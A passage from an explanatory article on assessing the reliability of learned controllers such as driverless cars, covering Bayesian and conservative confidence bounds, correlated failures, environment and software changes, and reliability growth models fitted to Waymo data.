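|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 5,000,000 | over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

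With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at 94.5% after about 46,000 demands and then falls, whereas without the doubt it reaches 95% after about 7,550 demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall for three assessors who each had 5% doubt but started with different full prior distributions.

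More successes can lower confidence because even a good controller should eventually fail. If failures are independent, a controller with a pfd of 1 in a million has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5 million demands without one. A controller with perfectly correlated outcomes would almost always complete them, so a clean record is evidence of correlation. In practice, perfect correlation can represent a faulty test, in which every demand was easy or the checking program missed the failures. A record much cleaner than the developers' own goal predicts is a good reason to look for such a fault.

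The fall towards zero depends on two features of the assessor's beliefs. One is that the goal is above zero. If the assessor is 90% confident that the controller has no faults, then with 5% doubt, confidence rises to 94.7% and stays there. Salako and Zhao consider that belief reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system, but not for driverless cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

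The other is that the assessor sets no limit on clustering. If separate evidence showed that runs of failures last no more than ten demands on average, the model would give 95% confidence after about 21,000 demands despite the 5% doubt, and confidence would then keep rising. An assessor can help justify such a limit by spacing demands out and resetting the system between them.

In this model, a few failures can also help raise confidence. If a controller fails once and then succeeds, its outcomes cannot be perfectly correlated, so later successes count in its favour again and confidence can approach certainty. Each failure still greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further. However, if the failures are isolated and φ is at least as large as θ, the lowest confidence is zero no matter how many successes follow.

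Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model is simple. It applies the same dependence to every pair of neighbouring demands, so it cannot represent failures that return each winter or a mix of conditions that changes over time.

### When the policy's actions affect the next demand

A learned controller can make successive demands dependent, because its actions affect its later inputs. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from a slightly different position. If the policy was trained on recordings of careful drivers, its training data may include few images from that position, which makes another error more likely. That error would take the car further from the positions in the training data. Similarly, an AI agent's earlier mistakes can remain in the text it takes as input for its next step.

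Suppose a policy makes a small steering error at 1 in 10,000 steps when the situation is familiar, and a trip has 1,000 steps. If errors were independent, it would make 0.1 errors per trip on average. If the first error instead led to unfamiliar situations in which the policy made an error at every step until the trip ended, the average would be about 48. If the policy recovered after ten steps on average, it would make about one error per trip. In all three cases, just under 10% of trips would contain an error, and a test on recorded images, where the policy's output doesn't move the car, would give the same error rate of 1 in 10,000.

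The operational profile P(x) in the pfd formula therefore depends partly on the policy. Recordings of human driving show the situations human drivers get into, and a policy that drives differently will encounter different ones. This feedback can also reduce risk. For example, a policy that slows down in fog has more time for its next decisions.

Using longer demands removes much of this problem. If the assessor treats each whole trip as one demand, errors that build up within a trip all belong to one outcome, and a new trip usually starts from an ordinary position. However, this leaves the assessor with far fewer demands.

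### A fleet with one policy

Cars that run the same policy have the same flaws, so each car's miles are evidence about the same failing inputs, and it is reasonable to combine their records. But cars in one city also share conditions such as low evening sun or a sudden snowstorm, which may cause them to fail together.

If the outcomes of m cars on the same day have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number of cars is

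m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand cars provide as much information as 91 independent ones, and no fleet can provide more than 100 independent cars would. The same formula applies to repeated runs of an AI agent. GPT-5's results vary between runs on a third of METR's tasks. If it succeeds half the time on those, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67. Six runs of one task then provide as much information about GPT-5's average success rate as single runs of 1.4 different tasks.

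Shared flaws also change how failures are spread over time. Suppose a certain type of storm occurs once in ten years on average, and a policy crashes 1% of the cars on the road during each one. A fleet with 10,000 cars on the road would have 100 crashes in one day, which averages 10 a year in the long run. Five years without a crash would be practically impossible if crashes happened independently at that rate, but there is a 61% chance of it if these storms are the only cause. Even a very large mileage over those five years would include no driving in such a storm, and adding more cars would not make a storm more likely.

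## When the environment changes

New surroundings can make an unchanged policy less reliable, so Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between major changes of environment or software. An operator who moves a fleet to another city, or keeps it running into another season, still wants to know how well the old record predicts reliability in the new conditions.

### Adding up the risk across conditions

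The sum over scenario types in the simulation section, pfd = Σ Pᵢ · θᵢ, also works for operating conditions such as motorway driving in rain. When only the environment changes, the assessor can keep each condition's failure probability θᵢ and replace the shares Pᵢ. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs and gets 15% of the dogs and 5% of the cats wrong. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an error rate of 6%, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 14%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so either tester could reweight the results to get the error rate for randomly chosen German cats and dogs, which is 9.3%.

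Reweighting works only if the chance of failure within each condition stays the same. Suppose a driving policy fails on 1 in a million demands in drizzle and 1 in 1,000 in a storm. It would fail on about 11 in a million wet-weather demands in a city where 1% of them come in storms, and about 500 in a million in a city where half do. An assessor who recorded only "rain" would apply the first city's figure to the second and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 45. Wiesbrock, whose main application is automatic trains, recommends dividing the conditions until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one. He admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically, but argues that a rough division is still better than none.

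A large change in the environment does not necessarily mean a large change in the pfd. Let P′(x) be the new frequency of demand x, and w(x) = P′(x)/P(x) the factor by which it has grown. If the old record covered every type of demand that now occurs, then

new pfd − old pfd = Σ P(x) · [w(x) − 1] · F(x)

which is the covariance of w and F under the old profile. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) derives the same identity for imitation loss, a measure of how far a robot's policy departs from an expert's behaviour, and points out that the result can have either sign. A snowy winter makes a car less reliable if it fails in snow. If it fails mostly when cyclists overtake it, and cyclists stay at home in snow, winter makes it more reliable.

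### A clean record that worsens the forecast

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies the sum to a car whose accident probabilities are unknown. He divides its driving into five conditions and gives each a Beta prior for the probability of an accident per mile. The prior means range from 0.0013 in the best condition to 0.0066 in the worst. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are far higher than any real car's.

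Calculated from these means, the expected accident probability is 0.0023 per mile for a car that drives 10% of its miles in the worst condition and 40% in the best. Swapping those two shares raises it to 0.0039, a 69% increase for the same car.

Popov then makes the shares uncertain too. He describes them with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Its parameters act like miles already counted in each condition, and his add up to 100 miles. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident. Driving in a condition without an accident lowers the accident probability for that condition, and the number of miles driven there changes its expected share of future driving. The table gives the results, calculated from Popov's parameters.

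| Condition | Expected share before | Accidents per mile before | Clean miles driven | Expected share after | Accidents per mile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0066 | 127 | 22.8% | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.0025 | 123 | 22.2% | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.0013 | 109 | 24.8% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.0020 | 76 | 17.7% | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0025 | 65 | 12.5% | 0.0021 |
| All driving | 100% | 0.00229 | 500 | 100% | 0.00245 |

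The estimated accident probability is lower than before in every condition, but the overall forecast is 7% worse because the expected amount of driving in condition 1 has more than doubled. Popov compares this with a model that starts from the same overall distribution but has a single accident probability for all miles. Confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.002 starts at 41% in both models, then rises to 56% in the single-probability model and falls to 36% in the multi-condition model.

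Popov also runs conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case method described earlier, and gets 54%, which he takes as evidence that CBI can be too optimistic. But his calculation assumes 41% prior confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.001, while his own prior gives only 2.8%. With 2.8%, the CBI formula returns about 5%, far below the multi-condition model's result. His conclusion does hold in a simpler case. An assessor who sets the goal at 0.002 starts with 41% confidence, and CBI leaves it at 41% after the 500 miles, which is still above 36%.

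Popov acknowledges that the multi-condition model also makes a strong assumption, which is that accident-free miles in one condition provide no evidence about safety in any other. He argues that the single-number model makes the opposite extreme assumption, because it counts each mile as if the car had driven it in all five conditions. Real faults probably fall somewhere between the two. A fault in the braking logic could cause accidents in any condition, while a camera that fails in glare causes them only in bright sun.

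### Whether test miles show where a car will drive

The forecast in Popov's example gets worse only because the test miles change the expected shares. If the shares stay at their prior values, the expected accident probability falls from 0.00229 to 0.00195, and confidence in the 0.002 bound rises. So the choice between the two models depends on whether those 500 miles are evidence about future driving.

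If the company chose the routes, they are evidence only about its test plan. Updating the shares from those miles would wrongly give a company a better forecast for staying on quiet motorways than for deliberately testing in difficult conditions.

Miles driven in service are different, because passengers choose the trips. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends updating the operational profile after deployment by counting the inputs received across a whole fleet, since a single vehicle would take too long to sample the range of inputs. Even then, neighbouring miles are usually driven in the same conditions. The Dirichlet update counts 45 miles in one rainstorm as 45 observations of how often it rains, although they amount to only one.

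The forecast also depends on how many miles the prior represents. Popov's prior represents 100 miles, so his 500 new miles count for more. If the prior had the same shares but represented 10,000 miles, the forecast would fall to 0.00198.

Even so, the single-number model would show no sign of trouble if a company tested in easy conditions and then opened a service in hard ones. This suggests keeping evidence about the accident probability in each condition separate from evidence about the share of driving done in that condition. Test miles can supply the probabilities, but the shares should come from weather records, traffic counts and customers' trips. Popov proposes something similar for individual cars, with the shares estimated from each car's own trips and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet.

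### What an old pfd guarantees after a shift

An assessor who doesn't know which demands fail can still limit the damage. Suppose that no demand becomes more than w times as frequent as before, so that P′(x) ≤ w · P(x) for every x. Then

new pfd = Σ F(x) · P′(x) ≤ w · Σ F(x) · P(x) = w · old pfd

The pfd reaches this limit only if every failing demand becomes w times as frequent. The guarantee applies even when the policy's faults are unknown, but w must hold for each demand separately. In the drizzle example, the two cities might get the same amount of rain even though storms are 50 times as common in one of them.

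Many published guarantees use the total variation distance instead. This is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event, so the new pfd cannot exceed the old one plus that distance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses it to bound how much the probability of a fixed event can differ between training and test environments. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to loosen a limit on how often a warning system misses a robot's errors. With plenty of data, a distance of 0.1 would raise a 5% limit to 24%.

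Adding a distance makes the limit useless for rare failures. Suppose a car has a pfd of 1 in a million, and winter raises the share of its driving done at dusk from 30% to 40% and changes nothing else. The table compares four limits on the new pfd.

| Method | Limit on the new pfd |
|---|---|
| Largest frequency ratio, w = 1.33 | 1.33 in a million |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 4.7 in a million |
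| Total variation distance | 10% |
| Relative entropy | 10.6% |

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives the relative entropy limit, which adds the square root of half the relative entropy to the old risk. Both additive methods must allow for the possibility that the extra dusk driving consists entirely of failures. The frequency ratio rules this out, because a car that rarely failed at dusk before will still rarely fail then.

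Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, explain that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for rare events, and that relative entropy doesn't control them. Their alternative, Rényi divergence, averages a power of the frequency ratios. For an order α above 1, their inequality amounts to

new pfd ≤ (old pfd)^((α − 1)/α) · (average of w(x)^α)^(1/α)

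where the average is over the old profile. As α grows, this approaches the limit from the largest ratio. A moderate α is better when a few extremely rare demands have become much more common and would otherwise set w for everything.

The same ratio applies to a confidence bound from a test. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) study nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in response to several classes of incident. If a test had no failures, moving to a new profile multiplies the upper bound by at most the largest ratio of a class's share of real demands to its share of the tests.

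In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% bound of 0.001. Only 6 of the tests, or 0.2%, came from one class of demand. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the ratio of its real share to its tested share is 51, and the bound becomes 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040. Six successes are very weak evidence, because a system that failed on 39% of those demands would have a 5% chance of passing all six tests. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.002 for the same case, about a twentieth of the exact bound.

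The ratio is hardest to establish for rare classes. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a class that engineers expect in 1 in a million demands but that might occur in an additional 1 in 10,000, which would multiply the bound by about a hundred. They propose testing rare classes more than their expected share requires. In the example, 300 extra tests of the neglected class reduce the bound from 0.040 to about 0.0023. With 300 extra tests of each of the five classes, a 50% increase in testing, the original bound of 0.001 holds as long as no class's share of demands rises by more than 10 percentage points.

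### Demands that never occurred before

If a type of demand was absent from the old environment, its frequency ratio is infinite, and so is the Rényi divergence. All the assessor can do with the old data is treat the unfamiliar demands as failures. If they make up a share u of the new profile, and no familiar demand has become more than w times as frequent, then

new pfd ≤ u + w · old pfd

Suppose a fleet with a pfd of 1 in a million moves from a city without trams to one where trams are involved in 1 in 1,000 demands. The guaranteed limit is about 1 in 1,000, and another billion miles in the first city would not lower it. The true pfd may be far lower, since a policy that avoids lorries may well avoid trams. Showing this requires tests with trams or an engineering argument for why trams and lorries are alike. The operator could also keep the cars off streets with tram lines, which would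 reduce u.

A guarantee can fail outside the range of the data used to calibrate it. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests a robot policy that can decline to act, with a guarantee that the violation rate will not exceed 5%. The median rate stayed between 2.7% and 4.4% in four sets of conditions, including a move to a different group of tasks. The guarantee had been calibrated for values of a test parameter, σ, up to 0.20. The median rate was 5.4% at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a wider range than the robot is expected to meet in use, which is the same precaution as Bishop and Povyakalo's extra tests.

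### Evidence from other cities

Driverless taxis provide real data on how much a failure rate can differ between places. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studies how an insurer could price liability coverage for a city where the cars have never driven. Jang uses 648 reported crashes over about 116 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

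| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The crash rate in Austin is 3.5 times the rate in Phoenix. Part of that gap may come from how Jang estimated mileage. Jang had no mileage by city for the period, so the estimate splits the total according to each city's share of all miles since service began. This understates recent driving in a city where the service is new and growing, such as Austin, and so overstates its crash rate.

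Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single rate for all cities predicted poorly, especially for Phoenix. Models that let the rate differ by city did much better, but their predictions for a new city are very wide. The 95% intervals, in crashes per million miles, run from 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston, and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The medians, between 0.7 and 1.2, are lower than the rate in any of the four observed cities, so they are poor forecasts. They probably leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the crash rate by about six in Jang's model.

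Jang also trained a neural network to measure how similar cities are, using road layout, population and crashes by human drivers, so that estimates for a new city could draw most on data from similar cities. With four cities, this predicted no better than treating all cities as equally similar. In simulations where the similarity measure was correct by design, the method needed about twelve cities to show an advantage reliably. More miles in the same four cities would hardly help, because the model needs data from more cities to learn how cities differ.

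### Using winter evidence in summer

An assessor may have good reason to think the new environment is easier than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies CBI to this case, much as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* did for a second city. Its example is a car whose software stays the same, which has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will keep driving there in spring and summer.

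Let X_A be the unknown probability of failure per scenario in winter, and X_B the same for summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- Pr(X_A ≤ ε) = θ, so the car probably meets its goal ε in winter.
- Pr(X_B ≤ ε) = θ, so it probably meets the goal in summer.
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, so summer is probably no worse than winter.

In the example, ε is 1 in 10,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. The assessor wants confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

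Further winter driving adds very little to the worst-case confidence. A winter without failures makes it less likely that the car is bad in both seasons, but it does not reduce the 10% chance that summer is the worse season. With 200 summer scenarios, that chance alone limits the worst-case confidence to below about 90.6%, even after a million winter scenarios.

The published figures also look too high to be true worst cases. For 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the ordinary CBI formula gives 82.7%, and adding the belief about the seasons does not rule out the prior that produces this result. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that satisfies all three beliefs gives 84.7%. That prior assigns a 10% chance to the car being good in summer but failing every winter scenario, which nobody would believe but the three beliefs allow. The paper omits its proof, so the reason for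 the gap is unclear. The qualitative finding that old evidence helps a little and then stops helping does not depend on these numbers.

The result depends heavily on φ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their value of 90% by noting that adverse scenarios, such as rain combined with poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These shares are relevant evidence, but getting from them to 90% takes judgement. If the policy's main weakness is children running into the road, summer could be more dangerous despite the better weather. The shares are also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a set of test scenarios with expected conditions whose probabilities are known only as ranges, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to use that comparison to justify φ.

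### People who adapt to the controller or attack it

People, unlike the weather, change their behaviour in response to driverless cars. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of the car in 1 in 10,000 demands, and the policy fails to stop in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, which contributes 1 in 10 million to the pfd. If people come to expect the cars to always give way and start stepping out ten times as often, the contribution rises to 1 in a million. Records from the first months of a service cannot reflect this increase, because people have not yet learned how the cars behave.

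An assessor can track part of this change without waiting for a crash, by counting how often people step out and recalculating the failure rate. But confident pedestrians may also step out later and closer to the car. If they do, the policy is more likely to fail each time, and the old failure probability of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies.

An attacker can look for a demand on which the policy fails and then make it happen. Wiesbrock cites a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, and writes that related work suggests such counterexamples "can always be found". He argues that a single counterexample does not make a system defective, and that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be satisfactory. That is reasonable when chance selects the inputs, but an attacker can make a rare input common. Suppose a certain pattern of marks on a stop sign makes a car drive through, and would arise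 naturally in 1 in a trillion trips. If someone paints that pattern on a sign that 1 in 1,000 trips pass, the demand becomes a billion times as frequent.

No useful limit on w covers such a change. If an attacker controls a share a of demands and succeeds on a fraction s of them, then

new pfd = (1 − a) · old pfd + a · s

If the old pfd is 1 in a million, one demand in 10,000 is an attack, and half of the attacks succeed, the new pfd is about 51 in a million. Even if every attack succeeds, the pfd rises by less than a, the fraction of demands that are attacks. This is the limit given by total variation distance. It was far too loose for a change of season, but it is realistic here because an attacker aims for the demands on which the controller fails.

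Engineers can learn little about a or s from past frequencies. Years without an attack may only mean that nobody had yet found a method, and once someone publishes one, others can use it the same day against every car that runs the policy. Engineers can estimate s by attacking the car themselves, but the estimate covers only the methods they tried. They can sometimes limit a directly. For example, a fence around a warehouse keeps most people away from its robots, whether or not anyone has tried to interfere with them before.

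## When the policy changes

Even if the roads stay the same, a software update can make an old record misleading by changing which demands the policy fails on. A company that has just released an update has a long record for the old version and hardly any for the new one, so it may be tempted to add the two together.

Suppose the old version crashed 9 times in 9 million miles, and the new version's true rate is ten times higher, at 10 crashes per million miles. The new version would crash once in its first 100,000 miles on average, so the chance of no crashes over that distance is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The table shows what the company would see after zero, one or two crashes.

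| Crashes by the new version | Probability | Pooled crashes per million miles | 95% upper bound from the new version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.99 | 30 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.10 | 47 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.21 | 63 |

The pooled rate stays near one per million in every row, and in the first row it improves slightly. It would reach two per million only after the new version had driven about 1.1 million miles and crashed about 11 times. Giving the old miles less weight doesn't help. If each one counts as a tenth of a mile, the pooled record for a new version with no crashes is 0.9 crashes in a million miles.

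The bounds in the last column are correct but too wide to be much use, because we can't tell from them whether the new version is ten times worse or ten times better. Miles driven by the old version can narrow the bounds only if the assessor has a reason to think the two versions are related and states how they are related.

### Why retraining changes behaviour elsewhere

In a conventional program, an engineer can often tell which demands a change affects, because a demand that never reaches the edited code gets the same response as before. A neural network computes its response to every demand from the same set of weights. Let f(x) be the network's output for demand x, and suppose that developers take one small training step to correct it. The step moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which f(x) changes fastest. The output for any other demand x′ then changes by roughly

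Δf(x′) ≈ Δf(x) · [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)] / |∇f(x)|²

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them that way. Developers can add old cases to the training data to keep the outputs on them from changing, but only if someone recorded those cases.

If g is the share of demands that the update fixes and b the share that it breaks, then

new pfd = old pfd − g + b

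Developers usually build their tests from known failures, so they measure g much better than b. Suppose a policy fails on 10 demands in a million, and an update fixes 8 of those failures but introduces 20 new ones. The pfd rises to 22 in a million. The updated policy would still have an 82% chance of passing a regression test of 10,000 randomly chosen demands that the old version handled correctly.

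Changes meant to improve learned controllers have made them worse. *SGM* (2025) presents a method for controlling the risk when a learning system modifies itself, and its test cases include CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. In that task, proposed changes to an already strong controller scored lower than the original. The scores are averages over whole runs, so they show that performance got worse overall but not in which situations. Dong and colleagues' wheeled robot is an older but clearer example of a change causing damage outside its target. Training meant to protect the robot's network against altered images made it less precise on ordinary ones.

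An update can also make the vehicle less safe even as it improves the policy. Suppose the old policy gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and a separate safety monitor catches 99% of them, which leaves one crash. The new policy gets into only 20, but they are of an unfamiliar type and the monitor catches only 90% of them, which leaves two crashes per million miles.

### Reliability growth models

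Developers who fix each fault as it appears expect the software to improve overall, even if an occasional update makes it worse. Software reliability growth models extrapolate that trend. They assume that each failure reveals a fault, developers try to remove it with an update, and the software then stays in use until the next failure. The distances between failures determine each model's parameters.

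The models differ mainly in what they assume about corrections. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes a limited number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure, and a perfect repair every time. Its failure rate after exposure t is

λ(t) = λ₀ · e^(−bt)

The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that later repairs achieve less, since the worst faults tend to appear first:

λ(t) = λ₀ / (1 + ct)

Littlewood's model also has the larger faults appearing first, but keeps the total number of faults finite. The Littlewood–Verrall model allows for repairs that make the software worse. Such differences matter a great deal in a long forecast. If a car's failure rate halves over its first million miles, Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto can both match that exactly. But at 10 million miles, Goel–Okumoto predicts a failure rate 1,024 times lower than at the start, while Musa–Okumoto predicts one 11 times lower.

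In a 2019 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's miles and repeated this to check that the placement didn't matter. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the median distance to the next one.

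Goel–Okumoto gave the most optimistic predictions of the five models charted in the study, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall were more pessimistic. To test the predictions, Zhao and colleagues compared each one with the actual distance to the next disengagement. If a model is well calibrated, the next disengagement should come within its predicted median distance half the time, within its predicted 10th-percentile distance a tenth of the time, and so on. Most of the models had a consistent bias, and Musa–Okumoto had the least.

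They then used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts, after which four of the five models roughly agreed. Goel–Okumoto remained more optimistic than the others, and its forecasts were less accurate than theirs after about the 400th disengagement. The best estimate for the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the rate is constant, that corresponds to about one disengagement every 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

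Growth models are useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as a basis for safety claims. The models forecast the next interval from earlier versions, and the latest update may have broken the trend. If an update raises the disengagement rate tenfold, the next disengagement will come after about 1,000 miles and the forecast will start to adjust. If it raises the death rate to ten times the human rate, the first death will come after about 9 million miles on average, and the forecast will not change until then.

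*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests using a growth model's forecast only as the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian calculation. Someone would first have to remove unnecessary take-overs from the log and add dangerous moments that nobody noticed. The model would also need a record of good calibration at high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely checked. Even across 528 forecasts, a well-calibrated model's 99% statements should fail only about five times, and none of these forecasts concerns an accident.

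### Believing that a new version is no worse

Regulators in some industries already accept comparisons with an older product. A US maker of medical devices can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least equivalent to what it was. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examine how to quantify the value of believing that a new system is at least as reliable as the old one. This belief has the same form as the one about winter and summer in the previous section, Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, where X_A and X_B are now the pfds of the old and new systems.

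The belief that the new system is no worse than the old one supports very little by itself. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. If either belief is wrong, the new system could fail on every demand, so its worst-case expected pfd is 0.111. Failure-free tests of the new system quickly rule out such extremes.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected pfd |
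|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

After that, more testing does not lower the worst-case figure. The assessor has said that the old system's pfd is probably no worse than 0.001 and that the new system is probably no worse than the old, and in the worst case both pfds are exactly 0.001. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs some belief that the old system may be much better than that. With a 50% belief that the old system has no faults at all, the worst-case figure after 10,000 tests falls to 0.000037. An assessor might be able to justify such a belief for a simple shutdown system, but not for a large neural network.

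Littlewood and colleagues show that the old system's probability distribution is too optimistic a prior for the new system, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's pfd has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 0.001. Using it as the prior for the new system gives an expected pfd of about 9 in a million after 100,000 failure-free tests. The worst case consistent with the assessor's belief is 26 in a million, about three times as high.

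In the worst case, whenever the old system was very bad, the new one is better by just enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests, so a failure-free record is less informative.

### Why a second version may need more miles than the first

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the same belief to deaths per mile, continuing the earlier example. In that example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the first version of a car meets the goal of a death rate at most a hundredth of the human rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate.

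The company then releases a second version, and the assessor is 80% confident that it is no worse than the first. According to the published result, the second version must drive about 170 million miles without a death before the assessor can make the same claim about it. That is over twice as much testing as the first version needed, even though the second is probably no worse and the first version's record also counts.

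The worst-case prior has three points. If a is the number of miles driven by the old version and b by the new, they have these weights after a clean record:

- both versions meet the goal: (φ + θ − 1) · (1 − ε)^(a + b)
- both versions are just outside the bound: (1 − θ) · (1 − p)^(a + b)
- the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just outside the bound: (1 − φ) · (1 − p_l)^a · (1 − p)^b

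θ is the 90% confidence in the first version, ε is the goal, p is the bound, and p_l is the lowest value any car can achieve. Confidence in the new version is the first weight divided by the sum of all three weights.

Before any driving, the weights are 70%, 10% and 20%. The assessor was 90% sure that the first version met the goal. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about that version and the 20% doubt about the comparison add up, so the assessor is only 70% sure that the second version meets the goal. Clean driving by the first version reduces the 10% but, like the winter driving in the previous section, has practically no effect on the 20%.

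An assessor who started with 70% confidence in the second version and ignored the first would need 194 million miles by the ordinary CBI formula. Including the first version's 69 million miles, using the three-point formula, reduces the requirement by only 17 million, to 177 million. The result depends strongly on φ, as the table shows with the first version's record held fixed.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Death-free miles the new version needs |
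|---|---|
| 50% | 303 million |
| 80% | 177 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 100% | none |

The first row requires more driving than the classical formula, which needs 275 million miles and no prior belief. This is awkward for learned policies, because Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious choice for ordinary bug fixing, reasoning that programmers succeed more often than they make things worse.

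The company could instead drop the comparison and assess the second version from scratch, with 90% confidence that it meets the goal and 69 million miles of driving. This is legitimate if the evidence behind the 90% also applies to the second version. If that evidence came from a verified safety monitor that both versions share, much of it may still apply, although the new policy will present the monitor with different situations. If it came from simulating the first policy, the company has to repeat the simulations. By the formula, comparing versions is better than starting afresh at 90% only when φ is above about 95%.

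### Improvement whatever the old failure rate

Another strange consequence of the third weight is that, past a certain point, more driving without a death by the old version increases the testing required of the new one. With φ at 80%, the assessor's remaining 20% doubt applies only if the old version is almost perfect, which becomes more likely the longer it drives without a death. The testing required of the new version falls to about 161 million miles when the old one has driven about 360 million, then rises again. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no testing if the old one has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles, but it needs some if the old one has driven further.

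Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, studied several variants of the belief and found the same pattern. In one example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the new system. The first success by the old system lowers that confidence, which recovers after about 10 million successes and starts to fall again after about 500 million. The initial drop occurs because the worst-case prior gives some probability to the old system always failing while the new one is good. A single success rules out that combination, which removes some of the probability in the new system's favour.

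Good experience with one version can lower confidence in the next, a result few engineers would accept. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace the problem to the meaning of φ. Suppose a manufacturer builds a replacement system from scratch by a stricter process, and experience shows that a random product of the stricter process is no worse than a random product of the old one 90% of the time. If the old system turns out to be exceptionally good, confidence is right to fall, because the replacement is only a typical product of its own process and is probably worse than the old system.

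Suppose instead that engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor that can stop the car. The new system fails dangerously only on demands where the old system also failed, so its pfd cannot be higher, however good the old system was. The remaining doubt is whether the engineers made a mistake in the design or the analysis, and that doubt doesn't grow as the old system's record improves. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement, meaning that the new system is no worse with probability φ at every possible value of X_A.

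Under this belief, more clean driving by the old version never lowers confidence in the new one. As the old record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence after a clean test of the new version approaches the value that the ordinary CBI formula gives with φ in place of θ. Under the ordinary formula, an assessor with only 50% prior confidence in a driverless car needs 273 million death-free miles. If engineers add a monitor and the assessor is 90% sure that it does no harm, a long enough record for the old version reduces the requirement to 69 million. The 2022 paper proves only the limit and does not establish how long the old record must be.

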